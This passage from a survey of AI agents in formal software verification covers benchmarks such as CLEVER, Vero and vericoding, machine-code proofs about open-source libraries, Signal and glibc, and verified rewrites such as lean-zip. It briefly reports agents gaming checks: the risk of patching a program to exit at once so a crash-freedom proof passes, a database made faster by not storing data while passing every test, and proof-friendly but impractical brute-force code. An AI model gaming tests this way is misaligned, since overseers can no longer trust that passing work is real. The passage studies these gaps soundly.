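Sosso and colleagues ran three agents on all 161 exercises: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the OpenHands harness with Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. All three could query Lean and search its libraries. Claude Code and Codex had one hour per attempt, while Kimi had four because it ran more slowly on a local cluster.

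With a short prompt, Claude Code wrote a specification that compiled for every exercise and proved 59 of these specifications equivalent to the reference. When it found no proof, it had to explain why. It ran out of time on only four exercises. It argued that the reference was wrong in 66 cases, that its own specification was wrong in nine, that both were wrong in one, and that both were reasonable readings of the English in 22.

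Better prompting did not close the gap. A second prompt added advice about edge cases and example inputs and outputs. The number of specifications that Claude Code judged to be valid readings of the English rose from 147 to 157, but the number it proved equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. For the other 105 exercises, a third prompt asked for every valid reading, up to four per exercise. Claude Code wrote 290 candidates, of which 15 matched the reference.

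The agents were right about the reference specifications. CLEVER reviewed the findings one by one and accepted all of them, including errors in 80 of the 161 references. In 48 of these, the mistake was in the Lean encoding, most often an "and" in place of an "if … then". For example, if a function must satisfy a property Q whenever its input n is at least 0, the correct form is n ≥ 0 → Q. Several references instead had the form n ≥ 0 ∧ Q, which no program can satisfy, because a specification must hold for every input and this one is false at n = −1 whatever the function returns. Most of the other errors were misreadings of the English. Separately, four exercises were infeasible because of other fixed parts of the benchmark, and one of these would have required proving the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

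The end-to-end result depends heavily on how one treats these errors. Under CLEVER's own rule, Claude Code solved 59 of 161 exercises (37%) over its three prompts. Sosso and colleagues also had each agent write and prove code against its own specifications. If we count only the specifications that the agent judged valid, Claude Code succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible exercises (96%), Codex on 142 and Kimi on 118.

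The lower percentage counts other people's mistakes against the agent, and the higher one relies on the agent's opinion of its own specification, which Sosso and colleagues inspected but CLEVER did not review. A better figure comes from the 78 exercises that are feasible and have a sound reference. Claude Code solved 59 of those (76%) by CLEVER's strict rule. Even this is a little harsh, because some of the descriptions allow more than one reading.

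Proving code correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For 34 of them, Claude Code wrote a program and a valid proof that it meets the faulty specification. The agent exposed the errors mainly by writing a second specification independently and trying to prove it equivalent to the reference.

Leaked training data probably did not inflate the specification results. All three models were released after CLEVER became public in February 2025, so they could have trained on it. But a model that had memorised the reference specifications would have reproduced their errors and matched far more of them than these models did. This argument is weaker for the code results, because Python solutions to HumanEval have circulated since 2021.

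### One model at 25% and at 95%

In a master's thesis at MIT, Yao tested different set-ups on the same 423 Lean tasks. The tasks came from three parts of the vericoding benchmark: 189 from VERINA, 172 from a JetBrains collection about memory safety and correctness, and 62 on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography uses heavily. Yao left out the parts whose specifications were automatically translated from English or Python, or came partly from code scraped from GitHub.

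The original set-up gave a model ten attempts at each large-number task and five at each of the others. Yao first reran it with five attempts at every task. Each attempt started a new conversation containing only the task, the last failed code and the error message. Without a separate reasoning phase, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, the best of ten models. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% the year before, so judging by this set-up alone, results had improved very little in a year.

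Yao then let the models reason before answering, keep one conversation going throughout a task, and search mathlib, Lean's main library of proved mathematics. Yao now set the budget as a number of calls to the model, each of which could be used to search or to submit a proof. Yao plotted solve rate against tokens for six models up to ten calls, then extended the budget to 50 calls for four of them.

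| Model | Original set-up | Agent, 10 calls | Agent, 50 calls | Average tokens per task at 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% | 52,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 36.6% | 57.0% | 105,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 29.6% | not run | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | 38.1% | 48,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 19.4% | not run | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 14.2% | 24.6% | 26,000 |

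(The token counts include each part of a conversation once, although the model rereads the earlier parts at every call.)

GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of the 62 large-number tasks after ten calls, 20 after twenty and 42 after thirty, and it finished with 54. Stopping the test at twenty calls would have put its success rate at 32% instead of 87%. Extra calls helped the weaker GPT-5.4-mini much less. It went from 8 large-number tasks at ten calls to 11 at fifty, and used one and a half times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 on them.

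Yao suspected that agents often commit to their first idea, and tried tree search as a remedy. A parent agent assigns subagents different approaches, reads their results and decides which approach to continue. The first version carried over only the partial proof between rounds, so new subagents had to look up lemmas again. With GPT-5.4, they made 11.5 searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the plain agent. This version solved 67.8% of the tasks at 50 calls.

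The final version saved each subagent's whole conversation and could branch from any of them. It reached 88.2%, still below the plain agent's 95.0%, and used slightly more tokens. On the large-number tasks, it led until both agents had used about 120,000 tokens per task, but it finished with 45 solved, compared with the plain agent's 54. According to Yao, branching finds a workable strategy sooner, but every decision by the parent agent interrupts the long stretch of repairs that the hardest proofs need.

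Yao concludes that the benchmark is close to saturated, and considers whether GPT-5.4 was trained on it. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is 31 August 2025, just before the vericoding release, though later training could have included the tasks. VERINA came out in May 2025, well before the cutoff, but GPT-5.4 solved only 22% of its tasks under the original rules, which would be unlikely if it had memorized the answers.

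### From functions to repositories

*P³* (2026) criticises CLEVER and VERINA for drawing most of their tasks from textbooks and programming contests. Such tasks are typically short and centre on one function, while functions in real software share state and must behave consistently with one another. *P³* therefore introduces a benchmark taken from 108 open-source libraries.

For the Vero benchmark, Ye and colleagues translated parts of 43 Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq repositories into Lean. The translations contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. A repository counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification.

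Codex with GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort completed 27 repositories when it wrote the code and 25 when it was given the code. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 completed 8 and 10, respectively. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent in either mode.

When Codex also wrote the code, it proved 87% of the individual specifications and completed 27 repositories. Repositories have 63 specifications on average, so at that rate it would have been expected to complete less than one if its failures had been scattered at random. Instead, the failures were clustered. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left to prove, and those specifications usually depended on the same few missing invariants.

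One of the repositories is PiggyBank, a small program that holds money on a blockchain. All four combinations of model and setting proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications in both modes. Those 17 each concern a single call, such as the requirement that depositing a negative amount fails. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole sequence of steps. One requires the program's recorded balance to match the money it holds whenever no payment is pending. Proving this takes an invariant that holds after any sequence of calls, and no agent found one. Most of the work on seL4 also went into invariants.

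Specifications that needed several layers of lemmas were also much harder. Ye and colleagues counted the layers in Codex's complete solutions, then checked how other runs did on the same specifications. When the agents also wrote the code, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no helper lemma, but only 51% of those that needed four or more layers.

Proofs were sometimes easier when agents wrote the code themselves, but the resulting code could be impractically slow. The Munkres library assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference code uses an efficient but intricate method, and no agent could prove that the result was optimal. When they could write their own code, three of the four agents wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19 specifications. For 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take 77 years to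 try at a billion per second. This still counts as a complete solution because the specifications don't limit running time.

In other cases, the extra work reduced the agent's score to zero. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications about code it was given for Huffman compression. When it also had to write the code, it left three functions empty, so the project did not compile.

Ye and colleagues did not run these agents on single functions, so the only fall their results show is from 87% of specifications to 63% of repositories. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested both single functions and whole repositories in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, with code supplied and a limit of $30 per task. An ordinary coding agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash proved 88% of VERINA but completed only 7% of Vero, while their own CoCo-Prover reached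 98% and 60.5% with the same model. The size of the fall depends heavily on the agent's design and budget. Codex's runs in the original Vero study, which completed 58% of the repositories with code supplied, cost about $69 each.

Even a complete Vero repository is small. Codex's median solution had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, while seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. People had already chosen the functions, fixed the layout and reviewed every specification, which took from several hours to a few days per repository. Vero also has no tasks on maintaining verified code or on concurrent protocols, although *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* tests agents on 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs.

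### Would better benchmarks steer progress?

Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that benchmarks shape what AI companies optimise for, so a good measure of verification would help make verified software cheap. Galois wants tasks from real engineering, results that show where an agent's reasoning fails, and test material kept secret so that models cannot be trained on it. The company has two benchmark projects, Metron and Praxis, so it has some stake in the argument.

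The history of the function-level benchmarks only weakly supports this. Scores on the vericoding tasks barely changed in a year under the original rules. The large gains came from reasoning, long conversations and library search, which help agents with many kinds of work besides verification. Agents seem to have improved in general, which raised their benchmark scores. But none of these studies examined what the companies trained their models on, so they cannot rule out that the benchmarks had an influence.

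If benchmarks do steer progress, flawed ones will misdirect it. CLEVER's rule accepted three specifications that repeated an error in the reference, and in a single run it rejected 66 from Claude Code because the reference was wrong. Training a model to maximise that score would teach it to copy the reference's mistakes. Training on Vero could reward slow programs that are easy to prove correct.

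Galois's requirement of secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders found the errors in CLEVER by reading it. A secret benchmark would need another way to find its mistakes, and Ye and colleagues built one into Vero. Instead of solving a task, an agent may submit a machine-checked proof that the specification is impossible to satisfy, that two specifications contradict each other, or that the supplied code violates one. Before release, such proofs exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories. One conflict that human reviewers had missed was between a specification that required a decoder to accept "=" as padding and another that required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". This kind of audit works just as well in private, but it cannot detect a specification that is consistent and true of the code but differs from what its author meant.

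## What have agents proved about existing programs in machine code?

The repositories in Vero were small, and people had translated them into Lean before agents worked on them. In October and November 2026, three groups published proofs about software that people already use. All three worked on the binary, the compiled machine code that the processor runs. Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem covered parts of 123 open-source libraries. Google DeepMind covered the core of the Signal messenger's encryption code, and the security company Zellic, with its partner V12, covered a program for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers.

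### Why verify the binary?

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translated that code correctly. Compilers have many bugs (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*), and an attacker could exploit one. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent searches for malicious patches that leave the meaning of the source code unchanged but could lead to an exploit when a compiler with a known bug translates the code. A proof about the source would still hold after such a patch. CompCert closes this gap, but only for C programs compiled with it.

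Verifying the binary also requires fewer models. Verifying source code in C, C++ and Rust requires a model of each language, but all three can be compiled to the same instruction set, so one model of that instruction set covers them all, as well as code written directly in machine instructions.

The absolute-value function shows what changes. For RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, a compiler might translate it like this:

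```
abs:   bgez  a0, done    # if a0 >= 0, jump to done
       negw  a0, a0      # otherwise negate a0, keeping 32 bits
done:  ret               # return to the caller
```

Negating −2³¹ is undefined in C but gives −2³¹ in machine code. Machine code has no types, so there is no need to settle what `int` means.

That also makes the proof longer. Variables have become registers and numbered bytes of memory, and the proof has to establish facts that a C programmer takes for granted. For `ret` to go back to the caller, the register that holds the return address must still contain the right address. The proof must also show that nothing has overwritten the three instructions in memory. In a function that works on arrays, it has to show at every write which other data the write leaves unchanged.

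OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. seL4 needed 20 to 27 lines of proof per line of C, and fewer per instruction, since one line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

### Turning fuzzing tests into theorems

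Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the problem that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the standard defences are no longer enough. Proving the absence of bugs in 123 libraries would normally require 123 specifications, and hardly any of the maintainers had written one. Most had written fuzzing tests, however. OSS-Fuzz, a service run by Google, continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and each project supplies it with test entry points. A test entry point is a small program that feeds fuzzing inputs to one part of a library. For a compression library it might look roughly like this:

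```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    packed   = compress(data, size);
    unpacked = decompress(packed);
    assert(unpacked equals data);
    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic and Theorem turned each function of this kind into a theorem:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, every response of the modelled operating system and every memory layout, the program exits normally.

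EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means one without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a meaningful share of them. In the compression example, the assertion fails if unpacking doesn't give back the original data, so proving that the program never fails also proves that unpacking always recovers the data.

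Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure, which they call OSS-Verify:

1. The pipeline compiles the library and its test entry point into a single RISC-V binary. The binary is statically linked, meaning that it contains its own copy of every library it needs.
2. During compilation, two standard tools called AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer add checks to the program.
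3. The pipeline combines the binary with Theorem's models of the RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement of the theorem from them. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
4. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.
5. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new theorem about the patched binary, and the agent proves that one.

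The second step makes "never crashes" worth proving. A C program that writes past the end of an array often damages whatever is stored next to it and keeps running. With AddressSanitizer, the program stops with an error instead. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does the same for undefined operations, so a version of `abs` built with it can stop at −2³¹, and an attempt to prove that it never crashes would fail on that input. AddressSanitizer works by putting guard zones around blocks of memory, so it doesn't detect an access that jumps over a guard zone and lands in another valid block. A theorem that relied on the sanitizer alone wouldn't rule out such an access.

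In the fifth step, the agent could easily cheat by patching the program to return immediately, since such a program never crashes. To discourage this, Anthropic and Theorem penalised every patch, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited all patches. Some of the theorems apply only to a patched version of the library, not to the version that people had already installed.

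### The proofs and the bugs

Claude proved the theorem for 239 test entry points in the 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to both OpenNET and the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The average is therefore about 750,000 lines per entry point. Lim and colleagues give 600,000 as typical, so some of the proofs must be much longer. Keles writes of a billion lines for the same project but gives no breakdown.

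At the rate people wrote the seL4 and CompCert proofs, 180 million lines would take 13,000 to 18,000 person-years. This is only a rough guide, because an agent's proofs can be much wordier than those of a specialist who types every line.

Much of the length comes from code that the library's authors didn't write. A statically linked binary also includes the C standard library, with its start-up code and memory allocation, and the checks that the sanitizers added. The proof has to account for any of this code that the program executes. Many of the 239 binaries must contain the same routines, and Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared dependencies as one of the future improvements.

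People need to read hardly any of this text, because the trusted base contains only the test entry point, the theorem statement, the processor and Linux models, and Rocq with the computer it runs on. But outsiders can recheck a proof only if it is public, and in November Lim and colleagues counted public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries.

While trying to prove the theorems, Claude found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-56132. Others were logic errors.

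Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try because large inputs slow it down. For example, a program might reserve 100 bytes of memory for each byte of input and calculate the total as an unsigned 32-bit integer. When the input reaches about 43 MB, the total passes 2³² and wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves far too little memory. A proof covers all inputs up to the bound of 64 MB, including these. It does not rule out errors that need larger inputs, such as the overflow of a signed 32-bit length at 2 GB. Raising the bound means generating the theorem again and repeating the proof.

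Two further experiments addressed more than crashes. In one, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format. Unlike the crash-freedom theorem, this one rules out wrong output.

In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Python has no official mathematical definition to check this description against, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences, in about 850 programs, were known edge cases. The comparison mainly tests the formal description, since the proof already links the interpreter to it. This proof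 also has a different trusted base from the others, because it depends on the SMT solver that Verus uses and, since Verus works on source code, on the Rust compiler.

### What the crash-freedom theorems leave out

Using a test as a specification saves an enormous amount of work, but the theorem then covers only what the test does. Lim and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small invented library that reads from a stream in pieces. The library records the stream's total length, `cap`, and the position it has reached, `pos`. When a program asks for `len` bytes, the library should supply at most the number that remain:

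min(len, cap − pos).

The library mistakenly copies min(len, cap) bytes instead of min(len, cap - pos), where pos is the current position in the stream. The two formulas agree on the first read, when pos is 0. The test entry point opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, so it never crashes, and an agent can prove this for all inputs up to 64 MB. But if an ordinary program reads a 64-byte stream in pieces of 40 bytes, only 24 bytes remain at the second read. The library still copies 40, and the last 16 come from memory beyond the end of the stream.

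In 29 of the libraries with public proofs, Lim and colleagues found that an average of 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs appear in its test entry point. Two very small libraries raise that average by reaching 100%. The median is 9.4%, and cJSON, a popular library of about 4,000 lines for reading and writing the JSON data format, reaches 6.5%. Counting functions exaggerates the gap in one respect, because maintainers usually aim their fuzzing at the functions that read untrusted data. A memory error does most harm there, so one of those functions matters more than a dozen that receive data only from the programmer's own code. On the other hand, an entry point that includes every function in a library may still call them in only one order.

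The team addresses this with a more general entry point, called a verification harness, that treats the input bytes as a list of instructions. In the stream example, the first byte of each pair selects open, read or close, and the second gives a length. If a call would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, the harness skips it or first does what the rules require. Every legal sequence of calls then corresponds to some input, so a theorem about all inputs also covers every program that uses the library properly.

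Agents extracted the rules from the code and documentation of the 29 libraries, then wrote these harnesses. They stated 234 rules about order in temporal logic, a notation for claims such as "no read comes before the first open". The new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average. People reviewed them and did not have to rewrite any. The team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two large encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too long to review properly.

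Lim and colleagues released the harnesses as open challenges for other groups to prove. With a fixed test, the agent can follow a single sequence of calls from a fresh start. A verification harness allows sequences of any length, and what one call leaves behind affects the next. The agent therefore needs an invariant that holds after every legal call. For the stream it is

pos ≤ cap,

and the faulty library breaks it, since after two reads of 40 bytes `pos` is 80 and `cap` is 64. Finding such invariants was exactly where agents failed on the unfinished repositories in Vero, and here they would have to state them about machine code. The harnesses have already been of some use without any proofs. When the team ran them as ordinary fuzzing tests, new bugs turned up.

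The machine model describes a single-threaded Linux process, so the theorems do not cover errors that arise when several threads share memory. OpenNET also lists dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the remaining risks. The binaries use musl, a small and simple C standard library, but Anthropic and Theorem say that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

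### An x86 program with glibc

That remark comes from *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), which came out eight days after Anthropic's post and addresses part of the limitation. Zellic and V12 began the work in mid-September 2026, using frontier language models guided by experts. Six weeks later they had a Lean model of a Linux process on a 64-bit x86 processor and a proof about a complete program linked with glibc. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

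The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. Even a simple C program runs a lot of library code before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins. With glibc on x86, this start-up code uses about ten times as many distinct instructions as with musl on RISC-V. glibc also contains several versions of common routines and selects among them to suit the processor.

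One of these routines is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, including four branches and one return. On the processor that Zellic used, glibc selects a version with 316 instructions, including 45 jumps and 12 returns. This version uses AVX-512 instructions to process many bytes at once. The start-up code calls `strcmp`, so any proof about a whole run must cover it.

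The theorem covers every run, from the moment Linux loads the program until it exits. Every run that reaches `main` ends in a way the theorem specifies. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but limits what the process may do in that case, such as what it may output. This guarantee about crashes is weaker than the one for the RISC-V binaries. A service that must stay available would need a stronger guarantee, but the theorem can still rule out a wrong or dangerous result.

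Its assumptions are also narrower. The processor must match the one in the team's test machine, Linux must never refuse the program's requests for memory, nothing outside may interfere with the process, and nobody may change glibc's tuning options. The theorems about the 239 entry points hold for every response that their model of the operating system allows. Leip's model uses a common processor and C library in place of the unusual ones in Theorem's, but both models are limited to single-threaded, statically linked programs, which is not how most people install software. Zellic and V12 presented the release as a research preview, and they built the model and its proof tools to verify many more programs.

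### What DeepMind proved about Signal

A binary can pass all these tests for crashes and still send a private message unencrypted. DeepMind set out to prove that Signal's code keeps messages secret. Cryptographers had studied the design of its protocol for years, using proofs on paper and specialised tools, but a coding error can weaken a program even when its design is sound. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduces AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

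EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal, Signal's reference implementation, and compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that phones use. The program sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover all of libsignal, and it leaves out key generation, which matters because an attacker who can predict the keys can read the messages however well the rest of the code works.

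Signal protects a conversation in two stages. First, a handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret. It combines a conventional method with one designed to withstand quantum computers. After that, a procedure called the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys. Part of it works as a chain, in which the program calculates each key from the one before and then deletes the old key:

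k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on.

The function H is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse, so someone who steals k₃ cannot work back to k₁ and k₂ or read the messages they protected. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. The thief could still calculate k₄ and all later keys, so the two programs regularly mix in fresh secrets. After that, a thief who has not interfered in the meantime can no longer read new messages. This is called post-compromise security. DeepMind's theorems cover both properties, along with the confidentiality of messages and their authenticity, which means that nobody can pass off a forged message as coming from the other person.

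Proofs of this kind depend on a mathematical description of the attacker, and DeepMind used two. In a computational proof, the attacker may run any reasonably fast algorithm. Secrecy then means that if Signal encrypts one of two messages, the attacker's chance of identifying which one exceeds ½ by only a negligible amount. The proof derives this from assumptions about the basic building blocks, for example that nobody can reverse H in a reasonable time. The theorems about the four properties are computational and apply to attackers with conventional computers.

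A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect. An attacker who has both a ciphertext and its key obtains the message, and an attacker without the key learns nothing. This assumption simplifies the reasoning, but it means the proof doesn't cover attacks that exploit a weakness in the encryption itself. DeepMind's result about future quantum computers is symbolic and covers only the secrecy of the handshake, so it gives weaker assurance than the computational theorems, and about a smaller part of the protocol.

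The work took four weeks. Accounts of its size differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million" lines of Lean, Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, gives six million, and EconoTimes, which cites DeepMind's paper, gives about 6.5 million. The last two are probably the same figure, rounded differently. "Over three million" is technically consistent with both, but DeepMind would hardly understate its own result by half, so the two counts more likely include different things. The smaller one might cover only the proofs about machine code, for example, or leave out automatically generated text. The paper's figure is safer to cite for all the proof code that the agents produced.

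People must trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and the model of the ARM instructions. The proof is 250 times as long, but the trusted part is still three times the length of seL4's C code.

In their one direct check of the specifications, the researchers put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents proved that each version violated one of the symbolic security theorems, which would have been impossible if the specifications were so loose that any program could satisfy them. The check covered only two bugs, a small sample, and only the symbolic theorems. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

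Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said that the work increased his confidence in the privacy protections of Signal's code. That is a reasonable and modest conclusion. Ganglani points out that DeepMind did not prove that Signal has no bugs. The theorems do not cover group conversations, the app around the library or the phone's operating system.

### How the three results compare

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
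|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 test entry points in 123 libraries | one command-line program linked with libsignal | one program linked with glibc |
| Property | exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security | every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way |
| Processor in the machine model | RISC-V | AArch64 (64-bit ARM) | 64-bit x86, one specific processor |
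| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Main restrictions | inputs under 64 MB, and only the calls that the test makes | one-to-one conversations, no key generation, assumptions about the cryptography | may crash before `main`, and assumes that memory requests succeed |

Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries because the specifications already existed as tests, and a program could turn each test into a theorem. No test entry point defines forward secrecy, so DeepMind needed security specifications written for the purpose. These took up part of the 26,000 trusted lines, and another messenger with a different protocol would need new ones.

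The models are easier to reuse. Theorem used the same model of RISC-V and Linux for all 239 binaries, and DeepMind's model of the ARM instructions could be used for other programs on the same processors. But Keles still considers the trusted part of binary verification very large, because the models of the processor and of a Linux process also need to be checked. An error in either model could affect every theorem that relies on it.

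None of the theorems transfers automatically to another binary. Someone who compiles one of the 123 libraries for a laptop gets different instructions, and usually a different C library, so the RISC-V theorem doesn't apply. It is still good evidence, but not proof, that the source code has no memory errors along the paths the test takes. The bug fixes carry over because Claude made them in the libraries themselves. Once a maintainer accepts a patch, everyone who installs the new version gets the fix, whichever processor they use.

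## What have agents proved about source code and newly written programs?

A proof about source code relies on the compiler, unlike the theorems about binaries, which concern the instructions that the processor runs. How closely such a proof describes the running program depends on where the code in the theorem came from, and agents have worked in three ways.

An agent can write a new program together with its proof, in a language such as Lean, F\* or Dafny. If the source code already exists, a tool can translate it into the language of a proof assistant, and the agent then proves theorems about the translation. The agent can also write its own simplified model of the existing code and prove theorems about the model.

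The absolute-value function shows why this matters. An agent that writes the function in Lean can use unbounded integers, and the compiled program uses them too, so "the result is never negative" is true of the program that runs. An automatic translation of a 32-bit Rust version turns `-x` into an operation that fails when the result does not fit in 32 bits, so the problem at −2³¹ turns up during the proof. But an agent that writes its own model of the Rust version may choose unbounded integers because they are easier to reason about. Lean then accepts a valid proof that the model's result is never negative, even though the real program still goes wrong at −2³¹.

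| Way of working | What the theorem is about | What else must be right, besides the specification and the checker |
|---|---|---|
| New program and proof together | the source code of the program | the compiler and the language's runtime |
| Automatic translation | a translation of existing source code | the translator as well as the compiler |
| The agent's own model | the model | the match between model and code, for which there is no proof, as well as the compiler |

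### lean-zip and the licence to optimise

Countless systems compress data with the C library zlib. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little guidance and no special tools. The result is called lean-zip. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

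1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated the important properties as theorems and proved them.
4. Claude started on a faster version, with a proof that it does the same as the readable one. This was still unfinished in February.

The main theorem is that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

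for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB. The limit is a by-product of the way Claude built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk, puts the work at about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. At the rate people wrote the proofs for seL4 and CompCert, that many lines would have taken two or three person-years.

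The theorem does not show on its own that other programs can read lean-zip's output, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. De Moura's evidence for this compatibility is zlib's test suite. Claude's later proof that the Linux version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950 is stronger than the theorem in this respect. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no compressor produced.

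kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a search for bugs in lean-zip. The author first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know that anyone had verified the code. Claude found an input that could put the archive parser out of action, but nobody had proved anything about that parser. It also found an overflow in Lean's own runtime.

De Moura's more interesting claim is that proofs can speed up development. An inefficient program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, as `rev` did for `revAcc`. The user and the agent write the simple program together, then the agent writes an efficient version and proves the two always give the same results. Engineers often leave working code alone because they can't be sure a faster version would behave the same way. When a proof is required, an agent can try almost any optimization,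 because the checker will reject a version that breaks the theorem.

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that agents tried to speed up lean-zip by repeatedly rewriting parts of its code. Each change needed a working proof before benchmarks tested whether it made the program faster. By July 2026, lean-zip compressed a 212 MB collection of test files in 4.57 seconds, about a fifth less than the 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

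An agent can optimise verified code freely only if the theorem covers every property that matters. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. A theorem that anything stored can be read back would have prevented that. But lean-zip's theorem does not cover the size of the compressed file, so an agent could gain speed by compressing less, and only a benchmark would reveal it. De Moura gives the example of a rewritten encryption library in which one branch depends on the bits of the key. The library computes the right answers, but an attacker who measures its running time can learn something about the key. Letting an agent optimise such code freely also requires a theorem about timing.

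### What experts did in F\* and Dafny

Morrison let Claude work largely on its own, whereas a group at Microsoft Research has described how specialists and agents share the work. F\*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside coding agents.

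Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) describe *Proofs Promptly* as an anecdotal report. They gave agents a command line and a proof assistant, and tried three kinds of task. The agents added data structures to a standard library and proved them correct, rewrote ordinary code in a formal language and worked out a specification for it, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. The experts described each problem in ordinary English, reviewed the specifications the agents wrote, and occasionally supplied an important invariant.

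Three experts finished the case studies in two weeks, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that the same proofs would have taken about half a year by hand. If that means half a year for one person, six person-weeks replaced about 26, so the experts' productivity rose roughly fourfold. This gain is far smaller than line counts suggest, partly because it includes the time the experts spent supervising. It also depends on the experts' own estimate of the manual effort, since nobody did the proofs by hand.

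Reviewing specifications may take up a growing share of that time. RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes agents that implemented and proved algorithms from a textbook they could consult as plain text. It calls the scale of the results "jaw dropping" but says that auditing specifications is the most prominent remaining problem.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, built that review into a workflow of ten steps. Claude Code, with Opus 5 and 5.5, carries out the steps under human supervision:

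- **Steps 1–2.** Claude turns a published algorithm into pseudocode and drafts its contract, which states what the algorithm may assume and what it must achieve. A person reviews both, and a tool then locks the contract.
- **Steps 3–4.** Tools generate a Dafny version and a Python version. Random tests of the Python version check the contract.
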